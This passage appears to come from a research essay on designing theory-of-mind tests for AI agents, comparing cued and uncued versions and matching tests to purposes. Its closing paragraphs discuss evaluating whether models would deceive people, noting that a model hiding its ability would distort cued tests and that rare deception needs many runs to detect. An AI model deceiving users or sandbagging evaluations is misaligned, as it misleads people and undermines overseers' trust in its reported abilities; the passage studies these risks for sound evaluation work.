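Researchers who saw only the percentages could calculate some of the underlying rates by division. Dividing 20% by 50% gives 40%, the share of runs in which the agent thought about Priya without help. Dividing 50% by 56% gives about 90%, the success rate for inference, which matches the result from the direct question. A fifth version that tells the agent to inform Priya about the gate would isolate communication, and the researchers could then calculate the rate for planning as well.

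These divisions assume that a reminder always makes the agent consider Priya's knowledge and changes nothing else. That assumption is probably wrong if the reminder and the direct question give very different estimates of how well the agent infers what she knows.

With 50 situations, two conditions, four versions and five repeats, the battery takes 2,000 runs. A quarter of these are direct questions, which cost little, so researchers can ask those first and repair items that people also find confusing. They should not select items because agents failed the uncued version, since that would exaggerate the gap between the versions, as it probably did in *EnactToM*.

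### Choosing a test for a purpose

Testing whether an agent represents beliefs takes most of the battery, along with changes of setting and, if the model is open, probes and interventions. A narrower question may need only a cued test. For example, a scientist who wants to know whether third-order beliefs are harder than second-order ones can reasonably ask about them directly, because an uncued task would add differences in planning and communication.

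A company testing an office assistant mainly needs to know how often it leaves out a necessary warning and how often it gives a needless one. Uncued tasks that resemble customers' work measure both. The company can weigh the two errors by how much they harm a customer, since a van arriving at a locked door is worse than an unnecessary sentence in an email. The behavioural standard is enough here, provided the tests cover all the settings where customers will use the assistant. When the assistant fails, developers can use the other versions to find out whether to add a reminder to its instructions or improve its planning.

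A cued test is better for assessing whether a model could mislead somebody if it tried. The assessors should state the goal and give the model every help, because a failure without a cue might only mean that the model had not thought of misleading anyone. The result is an upper estimate of the model's ability only if it tries its best, so a model that hid its ability would make any cued test misleading. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer honestly when asked if they are being evaluated.

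Assessors need uncued tests to find out whether a model would mislead people without being told to. These tests have to be realistic, and they need a great many runs. If assessors see no deception in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would deceive people in 10,000 of them.
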